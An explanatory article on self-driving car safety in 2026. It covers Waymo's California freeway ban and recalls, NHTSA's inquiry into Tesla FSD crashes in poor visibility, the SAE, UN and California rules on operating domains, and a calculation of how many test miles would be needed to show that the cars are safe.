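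On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, though its cars could still use city streets. It had offered freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), although Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas in all (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

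Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The recall had no final remedy by the end of the month. According to Claims Journal, Waymo attributes the incidents to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, and reports no collisions or injuries. The public record doesn't show whether the policy, perception, the map or operations was at fault this time. It is also unclear whether the June software failed on the kind of closures it was meant to handle or the autumn closures were different.

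A detailed map can show a car where a lane runs under snow, but it may make road works harder to handle by showing an open lane where workers are standing. The car then has to rely more on the cones than on the map.

The incidents also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 counted here happening on three days. After one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may well read them correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake at that site until somebody intervenes.

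Eleven incidents in 40 days, after a recall meant to prevent them, are hard to attribute to chance. But human drivers enter closed lanes too, and the incidents don't give a failure rate because there is no published count of the construction zones that Waymo's cars passed through correctly.

### Hand signals and school buses

The second recall of November 2026 concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

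A car in this position needs to remember the last signal because the current camera image no longer shows it. The fault may therefore lie in how the policy uses memory, though the published account doesn't confirm this. The cars might also have tracked the officer badly. Waymo's August article gives police hand signals as an example of where models that combine images and language can help.

An older recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025), Waymo reported that some cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then moved off before the lights went out. The cars had evidently detected something to stop for, so the fault more likely lay in the decision to move again than in detection. Waymo updated the software on every affected car.

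In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. The reported facts don't show whether the later violations had the same cause as the earlier ones. The fleet also grew over the year, which would produce more violations even at a constant rate.

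### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system in customers' own cars, so Tesla can't confine the cars to a few well-mapped districts or call them in before a dust storm. The driver remains responsible and has to take over when conditions exceed what the system can handle, which is difficult if the system gives no warning.

NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 and moved to an engineering analysis, which TTNews describes as a deeper investigation that could lead the agency to seek a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. The investigation covers an estimated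 3.2 million vehicles.

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

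On this evidence, the car's perception system failed to detect the vehicle in front and also failed to detect that its own view was impaired. NHTSA is investigating the second failure as a possible defect. It illustrates the earlier point that a car has to detect when it has left its operating conditions, using sensors that the new conditions have impaired. Nothing published so far suggests that the policy would have acted wrongly if it had received a correct view of the road.

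Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla may have missed other crashes, because limits in its data and labelling made them hard to find. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

The latest official step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2 July letter to Tesla. The agency asks how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how quickly it warns the driver in each. The letter leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. The agency also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the miles driven each month with FSD switched on. Without those miles, nobody outside the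 company can calculate a crash rate for poor visibility or compare it with human drivers' rate. No outcome had emerged by early December 2026.

Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the question, says its experience shows that cameras alone are not enough for driverless service. The Tesla crashes are consistent with that view but don't prove it, because no one has published a test of the same driving software with and without radar in these conditions.

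### What the rules demand as proof

SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain and the levels of automation. Makers use these terms to state where a feature is meant to work and who has to respond when it can't continue. At level 2, the human driver supervises throughout, while at level 4 the system itself has to reach a safe state. The standard doesn't set a test for whether the stated conditions are realistic, and a maker can comply with its definitions without driving a mile. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA uses two of the definitions and asks for the evidence separately.

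Regulation No. 157, the United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, specifies the operating conditions. It first allowed the function only on motorway-like roads at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The broader draft that a UN forum approved in June 2026 instead lets the maker declare the ODD. The maker must then present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe under those conditions. The draft also includes audits, tests and monitoring after the cars go on sale.

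In California, a company applying to deploy driverless cars must identify their operational design domain (ODD), and the DMV issues a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. To expand its operating area, the company must submit an amended application and wait for the DMV's approval before driving in the new area. A driverless service that charges fares also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission approved Waymo's November 2025 expansion in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV did.

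The commission's review covers passenger safety, while the DMV judges whether the cars can drive safely. San Diego's public transport agency protested that stalled Waymo cars could block streets and tram tracks, and cited a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. Commission staff ruled that this wasn't a valid ground for protest, but asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions.

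California can also narrow the operating conditions at short notice, as it did with the freeway ban. Sierra Daily News reports that new rules let local emergency officials temporarily ban automated vehicles from an area, and cars already inside must leave. The rules also tighten the safety criteria for permits and add standards for remote staff. An emergency zone can keep cars away from a fire even if they can't recognise one, provided that the operator receives the message and the car follows it.

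### How many miles would be enough

None of these rules requires a fixed number of miles, and a short calculation shows why such a requirement would be hard to meet. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is F deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in n miles is about e^(−Fn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human average, the cars have to drive without a death until this chance falls to 5%:

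n = ln(20) / F = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Injuries are more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles. The table gives the results for deaths and reported injuries.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
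| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

If the car is 20% better, a test with the mileage in the last row still has a one-in-five chance of failing to show it. A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate.

According to the California State Assembly, companies drove a little over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 30 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods besides test driving to establish safety before the cars go into public use.

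Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, which is enough to judge injuries because it exceeds every figure in the table's injury column. At the average rate for human drivers, 200 million miles would result in about 154 injuries. If Waymo's cars had a quarter as many, or about 38, random variation might move that count up or down by about 12. Even the higher count would be a reduction of about two-thirds. A real comparison would also need to account for the kinds of road on which Waymo drives. For deaths, 200 million miles is well below the smallest figure in the table, and that figure applies only if no deaths occur.

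The calculation must be repeated for each new condition. Suppose Waymo had driven 50,000 miles in snow by October 2025, which would fit its figure of "tens of thousands". Even if those miles were free of injuries, the true injury rate in snow could be nearly 80 times the human average in the table, at 95% confidence. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, 1% of them in snow, would need almost two years to drive the 3.9 million miles in the table's first row in snow.

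The fleet would also have to drive those miles without a single injury. Even if the cars' injury rate in snow were only a fifth of the human average, they would have a 45% chance of at least one injury over that distance, and so of failing the test. The formula also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout, but their software would probably change many times in those two years. It assumes independent failures too, but 15 of the 24 freeway incidents fell on three days.
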